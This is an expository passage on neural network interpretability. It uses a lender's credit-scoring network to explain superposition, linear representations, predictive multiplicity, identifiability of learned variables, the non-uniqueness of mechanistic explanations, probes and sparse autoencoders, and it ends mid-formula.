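The next layer reads a fact back by multiplying each of the two units' values by the matching number in that fact's arrow and adding the results. For an applicant whose only unusual fact is a bankruptcy, the units hold (1, 0). The reading for bankruptcy is 1, and the readings for the other two facts are −0.5 each when they should be 0. Elhage and colleagues call these errors interference. A unit that replaces negative values with 0 makes all three readings correct.

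| Facts that are true | Raw readings | After negative values become 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bankruptcy and disputed debt | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If two of the facts are true of an applicant, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, to half its proper value. If all three are true, the arrows cancel, and the applicant looks the same as someone for whom none are true.

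Sharing units among facts works best when the facts rarely occur together. If each of the three facts is true of 1% of applicants, independently of the others, then about 3 applicants in 10,000 have more than one. If the network instead used each of its two units for a single fact, it would miss the third fact in 1 applicant in 100. But if each fact were true of half the applicants, then half the applicants would have more than one, and sharing would often cause errors.

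This is a concrete example of Smolensky's claim about approximate descriptions. The description "the network registers bankruptcies" is accurate for nearly all applicants but poor for a few. To predict what happens to those few, we have to look at the values of the units.

### The toy experiments

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. They made up data in which each case was a list of numbers standing for concepts a network might need. Each number was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. They then trained a small network to compress each list into fewer hidden units than it had numbers and reconstruct it, weighting errors on some numbers more heavily than on others.

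One network had to store five numbers in two hidden units. When the numbers were rarely 0, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was 0 in 80% of cases, it kept four, represented by two pairs of arrows, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, represented by arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the step that replaces negative outputs with 0 always kept only as many numbers as it had units, because it couldn't remove the interference between numbers that shared units.

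The hidden units in these networks had no nonlinear activation function, so nothing tied the directions representing features to individual units. A further experiment added one and trained the network to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers with 40 hidden units. The obvious method uses two units per number, one for positive values and one for negative values, so it could handle only 20 numbers. Each unit handled a single number when the numbers were nonzero in at least 30% of cases, but many numbers when they were nonzero in one case in a thousand.

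The experiment also reproduced a pattern that researchers had seen in language models. Some units responded most strongly to one number and more weakly to several others. Anyone who looked only at the strongest responses would give such a unit a clear label that is wrong for much of what the unit does.

Elhage and colleagues knew which numbers their networks should represent because they had invented those numbers. Nobody has a list of what a real network should represent. The researchers expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but they were much less sure about the neat geometry they saw in their own.

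### What later work changed

Polysemantic units alone don't prove that a network uses superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that units also mix concepts when there are enough units for all the concepts but the concepts' directions don't line up with them. For example, the lender's variables a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, the sum and difference of income and accounts, each depend on both quantities, even though two variables are enough to hold two quantities. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the concepts' directions overlap and whether their values can still be recovered.

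Whether concepts can be recovered from a network's internal variables also depends on the method used to read them. Suppose one hidden unit holds the difference f − g between two nonnegative, rarely active quantities. A method that can replace negative values with 0 recovers f from f − g and g from g − f. It makes errors only when both quantities are active, and these errors become negligible as the quantities become rarer. The best linear method leaves at least half the variance of each quantity unexplained.

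Linear readers can still handle many concepts because networks have many units. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the number of concepts a network can fit grows exponentially with its number of units, even if it both stores and reads them linearly.

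The evidence from large models is less direct. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that language models show strong superposition and quantitatively match a toy model's predictions, including that errors from imperfect representation shrink in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. This supports the idea, but a match in overall error doesn't identify any particular concept in the network.

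Later work also found that interference isn't always harmful. The main toy experiments used made-up quantities that were independent of one another, but Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained a network to compress and reconstruct these records. Words that often occur together ended up with similar directions, so that "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". This overlap helps because when one word is present, the other probably is too.

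The effect was strongest when the network had few hidden units or when training penalised large weights. It produced clusters of related words and placed the twelve months in a circle. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they applied principal component analysis directly to the month columns, so the shape comes from how people use the words, not from anything peculiar to the network. Other researchers had seen such circles in real language models, and the original account of superposition didn't explain them.

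Overlap that helps the lender's network overall could still make it less accurate for some applicants. If bankruptcies and disputed debts usually occur together, the network may give them similar directions. An applicant with a disputed debt and no bankruptcy would then look to the network a little like someone who had gone bankrupt. The applicant couldn't correct this by checking their records, because both entries would be accurate.

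### Do thoughts need parts?

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made the best-known objection to the network approach in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*. They argued that human thought has a structure that networks, as such, don't explain. Anyone who can understand "Ben owes the bank money" can also understand "the bank owes Ben money", which is called systematicity. People can also understand an unlimited number of new sentences, which is called productivity. Both are easy to explain if thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that people can rearrange.

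If a network represents "Ben owes the bank" by adding up directions for "Ben", "owes" and "bank", it gets the same sum for "The bank owes Ben". It could use separate directions for "Ben as debtor" and "Ben as creditor", but that wouldn't explain why anyone who can represent one can also represent the other. If the network builds both from the same parts according to a rule, it looks like a symbolic program running on unusual hardware.

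Smolensky wrote that it would be a genuine defeat for his research programme if networks only implemented symbolic programs that gave an exact account in terms of concepts. *Connectionism and the language of thought* notes that some supporters of networks dismissed the supposed regularities, but that Smolensky took the challenge seriously and tried to meet it with models that were not supposed to be symbolic in the old sense.

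Today's language models usually handle both sentences about Ben and the bank correctly. Good performance alone doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether being a network explains the ability, not whether a network can learn it. The objection has little force against the lender's model, which can sort applicants without representing who did what to whom. Where the objection does apply, it would help us explain the network, because a network that assembles its states from reusable parts would have parts for us to find.

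In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that Smolensky's proposed level between symbols and neurons was plausible enough to be worth exploring. He was even more interested in the conjecture that symbols are not self-sufficient where intuition matters. His later *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) were more critical. Smolensky had complained that symbolic programs were brittle, and McCarthy replied that networks seemed to reduce only one kind of brittleness. He said they didn't help with elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in a new fact or exception without starting again. For example, a lender can amend a written rule to ignore accounts opened by fraudsters, but has no obvious way to make the same change to a table of weights.

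### Concepts as directions

If a concept is a pattern over many units, the pattern may still be simple. Under the popular *linear representation hypothesis*, networks represent concepts as directions, like the arrows for the lender's three facts. The individual units would still be hard to name, but a weighted sum of them would track each concept.

Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so a unit can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction. Any other arrangement would take more layers to decode.

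Early support came from models that turn words into lists of numbers. In some of them, the list for "king" minus the list for "man" plus the list for "woman" is close to the list for "queen", as though the same change in the numbers always led from male to female. Lee and colleagues warn that such results depend on the test. One model, GloVe, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger set.

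Their survey collects more recent results, including these:

| Concept | Network | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | GPT2-small, Pythia | A direction |
| Which capital belongs to a country | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | A linear relation |
| Which chief executive belongs to a company | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | No linear relation |
| Day of the week, month of the year | GPT2-small, Mistral 7B | A circle |
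| Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | A spiral |

The circles and spirals are counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept as a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strong claim of this kind "almost certainly false" for the type of network behind today's language models, although it finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some concepts well. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts. The networks in the table are also much smaller and older than the leading systems of 2026, and a result for one network may not hold for another.

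The difference between capitals and chief executives may be due to the training text. Linear relations tended to appear where the two names occurred together more often. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether frequency causes the difference or is the only factor.

More fundamentally, whether a representation is linear depends on which concepts we look for. The lender's decision isn't linear in the number of accounts, but it is linear in h because we defined h that way. Similarly, a circle of months becomes two directions if we count horizontal and vertical position as separate concepts. If researchers could choose any variables they liked, the linear representation hypothesis would always be true, and we would learn nothing from it about human concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related argument that there is a family of hypotheses,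 which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

An experiment with the board game Othello shows how much the choice of concepts matters. Researchers trained a network on records of moves and then tried to read the state of the board from weighted sums of its hidden units. When they tested whether a square held a black or a white disc, they were right only 62% to 75% of the time. When they tested whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The network represented the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than colour. Both descriptions use human concepts, which suggests that part of the apparent mismatch comes from trying the wrong concepts first.

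Which concepts we can read also depends on the layer. Suppose a later layer of the lender's network contains only x1 and h. Ana and Ben have the same values there, so no method of reading that layer could tell someone with too few accounts from someone with too many, which is the distinction Ana and Ben need most. The earlier layer does separate them, because u2 is above 0 only for people with more than three accounts. In real language models, too, researchers often find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Existing theory can't explain this, because its guarantees cover only the last layer.

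Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should name the network, the layer, the concept and the data. The Othello result is a claim of this kind, precise enough that someone could prove it wrong.

These findings are consistent with Smolensky's account of units. A direction is a pattern over many units, and with superposition each unit takes part in many directions, which is almost exactly what he proposed. The findings do challenge a pessimistic reading of his next step, that the patterns would be too tangled for people to find, because some of them are simple enough to read with a weighted sum. It remains open whether a complete and exact description in such terms is possible, and the circles, spirals and missing relations are reasons for doubt.

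### Present in the network, or used by it

Even when a concept can be read from a layer, the network may not use it. For example, the lender's last layer might hold a third learned variable that tracks age but has a weight of 0 in the score. A regulator who tested the layer could recover every applicant's age and might conclude that the lender discriminates, even though changing that variable would never change a decision.

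Lee and colleagues argue that research on directions often confuses these two claims. To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept's value inside the network and see whether the output changes as expected. They have done this in some cases, including in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to find such directions, to find one that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its activity, the model wrote more about the bridge.

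Shi and colleagues rank claims about concepts on a scale of this kind. The claim that a concept is present in a layer is near the bottom, and a successful reading supports it. An explanation of how the network computes its output is near the top and requires an intervention. The regulator would need evidence from near the top, because the complaint is about how the lender decides. Finding a direction for age would give the regulator a reason to run the intervention, but the regulator would still need to run it.

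## Does the fitted model settle what its internal variables mean?

An intervention can show that the lender's network uses a particular variable, but not that training had to produce that variable. Another network trained on the same loans could have learned a different boundary, or the same boundary with different hidden units.

### Other models that fit as well

The lender's curved rule is s = x1 − (x2 − 3)². Suppose the lender fits another type of model to the same loans and gets s = x1 − 2|x2 − 3|, where |x2 − 3| is how far the number of accounts is from three. Ana and Ben are both two accounts away from three, so they still score 3 − 4 = −1. The two rules give the same decision for anyone who earns at least 20,000 and has one to five accounts.

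The two rules disagree about less common applicants. Someone who earns 70,000 and has six accounts scores 7 − 9 = −2 under the old rule and 7 − 6 = 1 under the new one. If the files contain hardly any borrowers with six accounts, both rules may fit about equally well, and whether this person gets a loan depends on which model the lender happened to choose.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) explains that the name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film and refers to equally plausible accounts, none of which the evidence favours. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which the Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error. Listing the whole set is generally infeasible, so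 researchers search it or sample from it.

Models that perform almost equally well can give conflicting predictions for many people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports results for models that predict violent reoffending by American defendants. Those within 1% of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. These figures are about crime, so a lender can't assume they hold for its own applicants.

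They also count a person as affected if even one model in the set gives a different decision. If each of 100 models reverses the decision for a different 1% of applicants, every applicant gets conflicting decisions, yet any two models agree about 98% of applicants. It therefore helps to measure how often two models from the set agree about a person, which researchers call self-consistency. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness* uses this measure and derives a lower limit for its average.

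Accuracy also limits disagreement, because two yes-or-no models can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The best models in the home-equity test misclassified about 26% of applicants, so two of them could disagree about at most 52%, though the true figure may be far lower.

Chance in training is enough to make models with nearly equal performance give conflicting predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of this randomness. On tabular data, changing the order of the training cases and using dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced the largest sets of near-equal models. Those models disagreed relatively little about individuals. Random starting weights sometimes gave the smallest sets but led to the most disagreement. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how many people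 are affected. The type of data matters too, since on small pictures of clothing the models typically disagreed about fewer than 20% of cases.

Such conflicts make a refusal harder to defend. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that lenders may struggle to give the justification American law requires if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The lender could truthfully tell Ben that its model rejected him for having too many accounts, but it could not explain why it needed to use that model.

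Lenders can at least find out who is affected. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring conflicts between models for each person, to help apply the EU's law on AI. A developer trains many models on resampled data, with different settings and random seeds, keeps the accurate ones and checks how far they agree about each person. This can miss accurate models the developer didn't train, so agreement is weaker evidence than conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the study of such conflicts from decisions to estimated risks, which lenders also use.

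### Two networks with one boundary

Models can make the same predictions for everyone and still work differently. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2020 study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every case, although one relied on gender and the other on income and tax history. This can happen when inputs are correlated, as with the lender's accounts and monthly repayments, but the models' predictions might still differ for an unusual applicant. Two networks can also work differently while making the same predictions for every possible applicant.

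The lender's new rule, s = x1 − 2|x2 − 3|, can come from either of these:

- Network A has hidden units p = max(0, x2 − 3) and q = max(0, 3 − x2), and computes s = x1 − 2p − 2q.
- Network B has p and x2 itself, and computes s = x1 + 2·x2 − 6 − 4p.

| Applicant | x1 | x2 | p | q | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 − 0 − 4 = −1 | 3 + 2 − 6 − 0 = −1 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 − 4 − 0 = −1 | 3 + 10 − 6 − 8 = −1 |
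| New applicant | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 − 4 − 0 = 2 | 6 + 10 − 6 − 8 = 2 |

The scores match because p − q always equals x2 − 3. We can therefore replace q in A's formula with p − x2 + 3, which gives x1 − 2p − 2(p − x2 + 3) = x1 + 2·x2 − 6 − 4p. This is B's formula, so testing more loans could not distinguish the networks.

The weights suggest different policies, though. In A, having more or fewer than three accounts counts against the applicant. In B, each account helps by adding 2, but each one beyond three also subtracts 4, for a net loss of 2.

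This makes no difference to predicting decisions or finding a change that would reverse one. Under both networks, Ana would get the loan with one more account and Ben with one fewer. But a regulator might judge the rule differently depending on the network, because A appears to penalise people for having little credit, while B appears to reward them for building it up. In its letter to Ben, the lender could say either that he is too far from the ideal number of accounts or that his last two accounts cancelled most of the benefit of the first three.

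The lender can inspect its network and see which units it has. But if random starting weights led to A instead of B, then q is present because of that particular training run, and we can't infer anything about borrowers from it.

### When evidence fixes a variable

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence determines it uniquely. For hidden units, they usually allow changes that don't affect what each unit tracks. For example, the lender could swap p and q, or double p and halve its weight. Going from A to B is a bigger change because it replaces q with a quantity that behaves differently.

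Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two questions that researchers often treat as one. The first is whether every training run produces the same learned variables, apart from simple changes. The second is whether those variables match the real factors that produced the data. A lender could get the same hidden variable every time it trained a network, even if that variable mixed several traits of its borrowers.

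### Rotating two bell curves

A short calculation shows how data can fail to fix hidden factors. Suppose borrowers differ in two traits that nobody measures, thrift (t) and job security (j). The traits are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. We can form two new variables:

u = (t + j)/√2 and v = (j − t)/√2

The variables u and v each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are linear combinations of independent Gaussians, zero covariance means they are independent. They are also Gaussian, with the same mean and variance as t and j. On a plot, switching to u and v only turns the axes by 45 degrees, and the cloud of borrowers looks the same from every angle.

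Suppose every column in the lender's files is a weighted sum of t and j. Since t = (u − v)/√2 and j = (u + v)/√2, every column is also a weighted sum of u and v. If one analyst said that the files reflect thrift and job security and another said that they reflect u and v, any data would fit both descriptions equally well.

An example in Squires and Ravikumar (2026), *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, generalizes as follows. If G is the table of weights that turns independent standard Gaussian concepts into observed columns, the distribution of the columns depends only on GGᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Any rotation R satisfies RRᵀ = I, where I is the table that leaves everything unchanged. Therefore (GR)(GR)ᵀ = GRRᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ, and the rotated concepts fit the data exactly as well as the original ones.

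Other distributions can remove this freedom. If each trait were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the borrowers would fill a square, and turning the axes by 45 degrees would make it a diamond. A borrower with the highest possible u would then always have a v of 0, so u and v would no longer be independent. An analyst who knew that the true factors were independent could therefore rule out u and v. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this reasoning to recover independent, non-Gaussian factors from weighted sums.

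### Why curves bring the problem back

ICA's guarantee generally fails when the columns can be nonlinear functions of the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999. If we know only that the factors are independent and that their mixing is nonlinear, we can't identify them from the observations.

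We can see why by giving every borrower a percentile for thrift and another for job security, so that both are evenly spread. Three steps then mix them:

1. Turn each percentile into the matching value on a bell curve.
2. Rotate the two values as before.
3. Turn the results back into percentiles.

A borrower at the 84th percentile for thrift and the 50th for job security has bell-curve values of about 1 and 0. The rotation changes these to about 0.71 and −0.71, which are the 76th and 24th percentiles. Over all borrowers, the new percentiles are independent and evenly spread, just like the old ones, although each new percentile depends on both traits. Because every step is reversible, we could compute from the new percentiles any file that we could compute from the old ones.

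Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, infinitely many reversible functions turn the factors into new variables with exactly the same distribution. Each new variable changes when any one of the original factors does. A method that uses only the data can't tell the two sets apart, and if it recovers one set perfectly, it has completely mixed up the other.

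The lender's records of who repaid can't help it choose between networks A and B either, because both networks give every applicant the same score.

### Twelve thousand networks

The theorem applies when we assume nothing more about the data or the method. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could use, and they tested whether existing methods did.

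They used seven sets of artificial pictures whose true factors they knew. The six methods were all versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers (here ten) and rebuilds the picture from them. Each method pushed the network in a different way to represent each factor with a separate number. They trained more than 12,000 networks, using six strengths of this pressure for each method on each set of pictures and 50 random seeds for each combination. They then scored how well each network had separated the factors.

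On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a run with a poor setting beat a run with a good one because of the seed.

People who didn't know the true factors could hardly have picked out the lucky runs. The researchers tried choosing by quantities that need no labels, such as how well the network rebuilt its pictures, and found no clear pattern. They also reused settings that had worked before. With a new dataset and a new way of scoring, these settings did at least as well as a random choice in 54.9% of trials, only slightly better than chance.

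The pictures were simple, and Locatello and colleagues fixed the range of settings in advance, so other settings might have done better. For someone hoping to read meanings from a network, the difficulty of recognising a good run is probably a bigger problem than the low scores. A lender that trained 50 networks might have one whose units tracked thrift and job security separately, but it would need measurements of both to find out which one.

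### Counting the explanations of one network

A lender that keeps a single network can examine it directly, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability do when they look inside a trained network for a simple algorithm that explains its behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether the field's own tests leave only one such explanation. They used networks small enough that they could try huge numbers of candidate explanations.

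Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks for the first without the second, or the second without the first. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, and the researchers searched it in two ways:

- They looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and then for logical steps that match the circuit's units. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.
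- They started from an algorithm and looked for units that carry out its steps. To test a match, they copied the units' values from one input's run into another's and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

This makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden units, and most of them are incompatible with one another.

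The lender's network A shows that an explanation can pass a test by intervention without describing the network's own units. Anyone who examines A can compute p − q + 3, which always equals x2. Suppose we treat this combination as a single variable, hold it at Ben's value of 5 and set p to 0. Then q has to be −2, and Ben's score becomes 3 − 0 + 4 = 7. B's formula gives the same result, 3 + 10 − 6 − 0 = 7. Every experiment of this kind on A supports the description of B. The only sign of a problem is that q could never be −2 for a real applicant, because it replaces negative values with 0.

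Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the numbers, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce them further.

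All these networks are tiny, and a language model trained on varied text has to use its units for many more tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't check whether the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, but if they do, the whole network has at least 3,209 too.

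Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but give the same predictions. An explanation that lets people predict and control a network may likewise be good enough. That is a fair answer for Ana, who only needs to know that one more account would get her the loan, but it is less help to a regulator who has to decide whether the lender penalises people for having little credit.

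### If any translation is allowed

To match an algorithm with a network, researchers need a map that translates the network's internal numbers into the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps, which use weighted sums of units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed this limit and allowed any reversible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under these conditions:

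- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital pictures.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Some setting of each layer's units would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

The proof works because a layer that still identifies the applicant contains all the information an algorithm could need. A complicated enough map can identify the applicant from the layer, compute whatever the algorithm requires and set the units to values that produce the right output. The researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network.

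The conditions fail in the lender's network whose later layer contains only x1 and h = (x2 − 3)², because that layer doesn't separate Ana from Ben. But Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models come close to meeting them in practice.

Their experiments went further than the theorem, since some of the networks couldn't do the task. The researchers gave Pythia language models sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the task was to name the recipient. Only the two larger models they tested had learned to do this. Yet with nonlinear maps, they found perfect matches between an algorithm for the task and untrained models of every size with random weights, so those matches can't describe anything the models had learned.

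Linear maps gave more believable results. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but said they couldn't formalize the intuition. The linear maps also sometimes did better than the model, so even they may partly learn the task themselves. Some concepts, such as the months that language models arrange in a circle, don't lie along a single direction.

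Testing a map on unfamiliar cases can rule out one that has only memorised the cases it was fitted on, though passing doesn't prove that the explanation is unique. When the researchers trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match no longer held. A regulator could ask for the same kind of test, fitting the map on some applicants and checking it on others who are clearly different.

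### What extra assumptions can guarantee

Some types of model leave less freedom by design. In an additive model, s = f(x1) + g(x2), the difference between g at five accounts and g at three is the difference between the scores of two applicants with the same income. The scores therefore fix both curves, up to a constant added to one and subtracted from the other. Plotting these curves gives the same chart for networks A and B, with a peak at three accounts and a fall of 2 for each account on either side, so there is no longer a dispute over their hidden units. This works only if the inputs can vary separately, and it doesn't help with a network that mixes many inputs in each unit.

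Nelson and colleagues describe earlier work showing that, in both ordinary classifiers and language models, training fixes the last layer before the output up to a linear transformation. Such a transformation can still mix every variable with every other. Nelson and colleagues' own theorem shows that earlier layers are also fixed approximately, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, if the layers that follow don't stretch or shrink distances much.

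The possible error grows with √(2L + L²), where 1 + L is the limit on stretching. If L is 0, the result is exact. If L is 0.01, the square root is about 0.14, and other constants multiply it, so even slight stretching allows a noticeable error. Nelson and colleagues then apply ICA to remove the rotation. In favourable cases, this leaves only the order and signs of the variables undetermined.

This paper, which Locatello also co-wrote, reports much better results than the 12,000 networks gave. On artificial data, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA separated the true factors about as well as the best existing methods. In a large model of cell images, the same procedure separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches.

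Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, rely on comparisons between known classes. Sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but only turtles have shells, so comparing the two can isolate the shell. If the classes differ enough in the concepts they involve, the paper's theorem determines every concept that varies between classes, up to reordering and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. If only some classes differ enough, the theorem still guarantees a partial result for the concepts that distinguish them.

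Squires and Ravikumar show that guarantees of this kind depend on what a method assumes in advance about how the concepts are distributed and how the data are produced. They add that sparse autoencoders can give very different results with different random seeds. A lender would therefore need to know whether it can check those assumptions on its own model.

| Result | Main assumptions in plain words | Can the lender check them? |
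|---|---|---|
| An additive model has one set of curves | The inputs can vary separately | Yes, by looking for missing combinations in its files |
| Training fixes the last layer, up to a linear mixture | Unlimited data and perfect fitting | No, but it can retrain the network and compare |
| Training nearly fixes earlier layers, up to rotation | Later layers hardly stretch or shrink distances | Only with difficulty, though some training techniques encourage it |
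| ICA removes the rotation | The variables it looks for are independent and not bell-shaped | Partly, from the values in the layer |
| The learned variables match the real factors (Nelson and colleagues) | The network rebuilds its inputs perfectly, and the real process hardly distorts distances between factors | The rebuilding, yes; the real process, no, because nobody has measured the factors |
| Class comparisons isolate concepts (Zheng and colleagues) | Concepts are independent within each class, classes differ enough, and the data preserve every concept | Mostly not, without measuring the concepts |

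Retraining is the most practical of these checks. If ten networks trained on the same loans contain the same variable, the lender can rule out that it came from one network's random starting weights. But this agreement doesn't show that the variable matches anything real, since all ten networks could have learned the same mixture of thrift and job security.

The assumption that the data preserve every concept looks especially doubtful in lending. Two people can have identical credit files even though one is careful with money and the other has been lucky, so no function of the file can recover how careful each person is. Zheng and colleagues allow for noise added to the data, but not for traits that the data don't reflect.

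Even if all the theorem's assumptions held, the lender would know only that a variable tracked one concept on an unknown scale. To work out which concept, someone would still have to examine applicants with high and low values, propose an interpretation such as thrift, and find a way to test that interpretation.

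## How well can meanings be attached to learned variables?

An analyst who says that a learned variable in the lender's network "is" thrift could mean three things. The first is that we can decode thrift from the variable, and the second is that the network uses the variable. The regulator had to distinguish the same two claims when searching for age. The third and most demanding is that the variable is high for all thrifty applicants and only for them.

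In Network A, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Its score is x1 − 2p − 2q, where p is how far the number of open accounts is above three and q is how far it is below three. The analyst might name q "inexperience with credit".

| Claim | Test | Result for q |
|---|---|---|
| People can decode the concept | Predict the concept from q for new applicants | Probably works for most people, since beginners tend to have few accounts |
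| The network uses q | Change q, leave everything else alone and see whether decisions change as expected | Lowering Ana's q from 2 to 0 raises her score from −1 to 3, so she gets the loan |
| The name covers all the cases | Look for people whom the name fits but who have a low q, and the reverse | Someone who has repaid ten loans and has one account open has a q of 2 |

The name doesn't fit the last row. "How far the number of open accounts falls short of three" would fit everyone. The difference matters because a regulator might accept a penalty for inexperience but not one for people who have paid off their debts.

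In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the experiments behind them, to estimate how often researchers blur such claims. They found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the experiments supported. The count comes from a pilot study and depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use out of habit.

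Joshi and colleagues also distinguish the average effect of changing a variable from its effect in one particular case. If the lender changed a variable for a thousand applicants and approvals fell by a tenth, it wouldn't know whether that variable had made the difference for Ben. To find out, it would have to rerun his case with the variable changed.

### Probes start with a concept

A probe is a simple model that predicts a known concept from a network's internal values. Suppose loan officers have marked 2,000 past applicants as thrifty or not. The analyst can build a probe in three steps:

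1. Run each applicant through the network and record the values in one layer.
2. Fit a weighted sum of those values to the officers' labels, usually by logistic regression.
3. Test the weighted sum on applicants left out of the fitting.

The weights define a direction in the layer, and the officers supply its name. If the test succeeds, the analyst has shown that the officers' labels can be decoded from the layer. The analyst still needs an intervention to show that the network uses the direction.

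The name "thrifty" may not fit every case, because the officers may have marked mostly homeowners as thrifty. The probe would then do well by tracking home ownership instead of thrift. The analyst could test this with thrifty tenants and extravagant homeowners, if the files contain enough of both.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with concepts they could control. They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and fitted probes to the models' internal values. Each probe detected its own concept accurately but did no better than chance on the others, so the probe for past tense, for example, wasn't also detecting sentiment.

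The researchers then correlated pairs of concepts in the training sentences, for instance by including more positive sentences about science. The probes stayed accurate until the correlation reached about 0.5 and became less accurate above that. This matters for lenders, whose variables are often correlated. If every thrifty applicant in the files owned a home and nobody else did, no method could separate thrift from home ownership using the data alone.

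Probes can also detect only concepts that researchers think to label. In the Othello experiments, probes for black and white discs gave poor results until researchers labeled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead.

### Sparse autoencoders start with the activity

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained, without labels, to express one layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. People try to name these items only after training.

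Call the layer's list of values v. The autoencoder first computes an activity for each item, a = max(0, W₁v + b₁), and then rebuilds the list as v̂ = W₂a + b₂. Each column of W₂ is an arrow that belongs to one item. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖v − v̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

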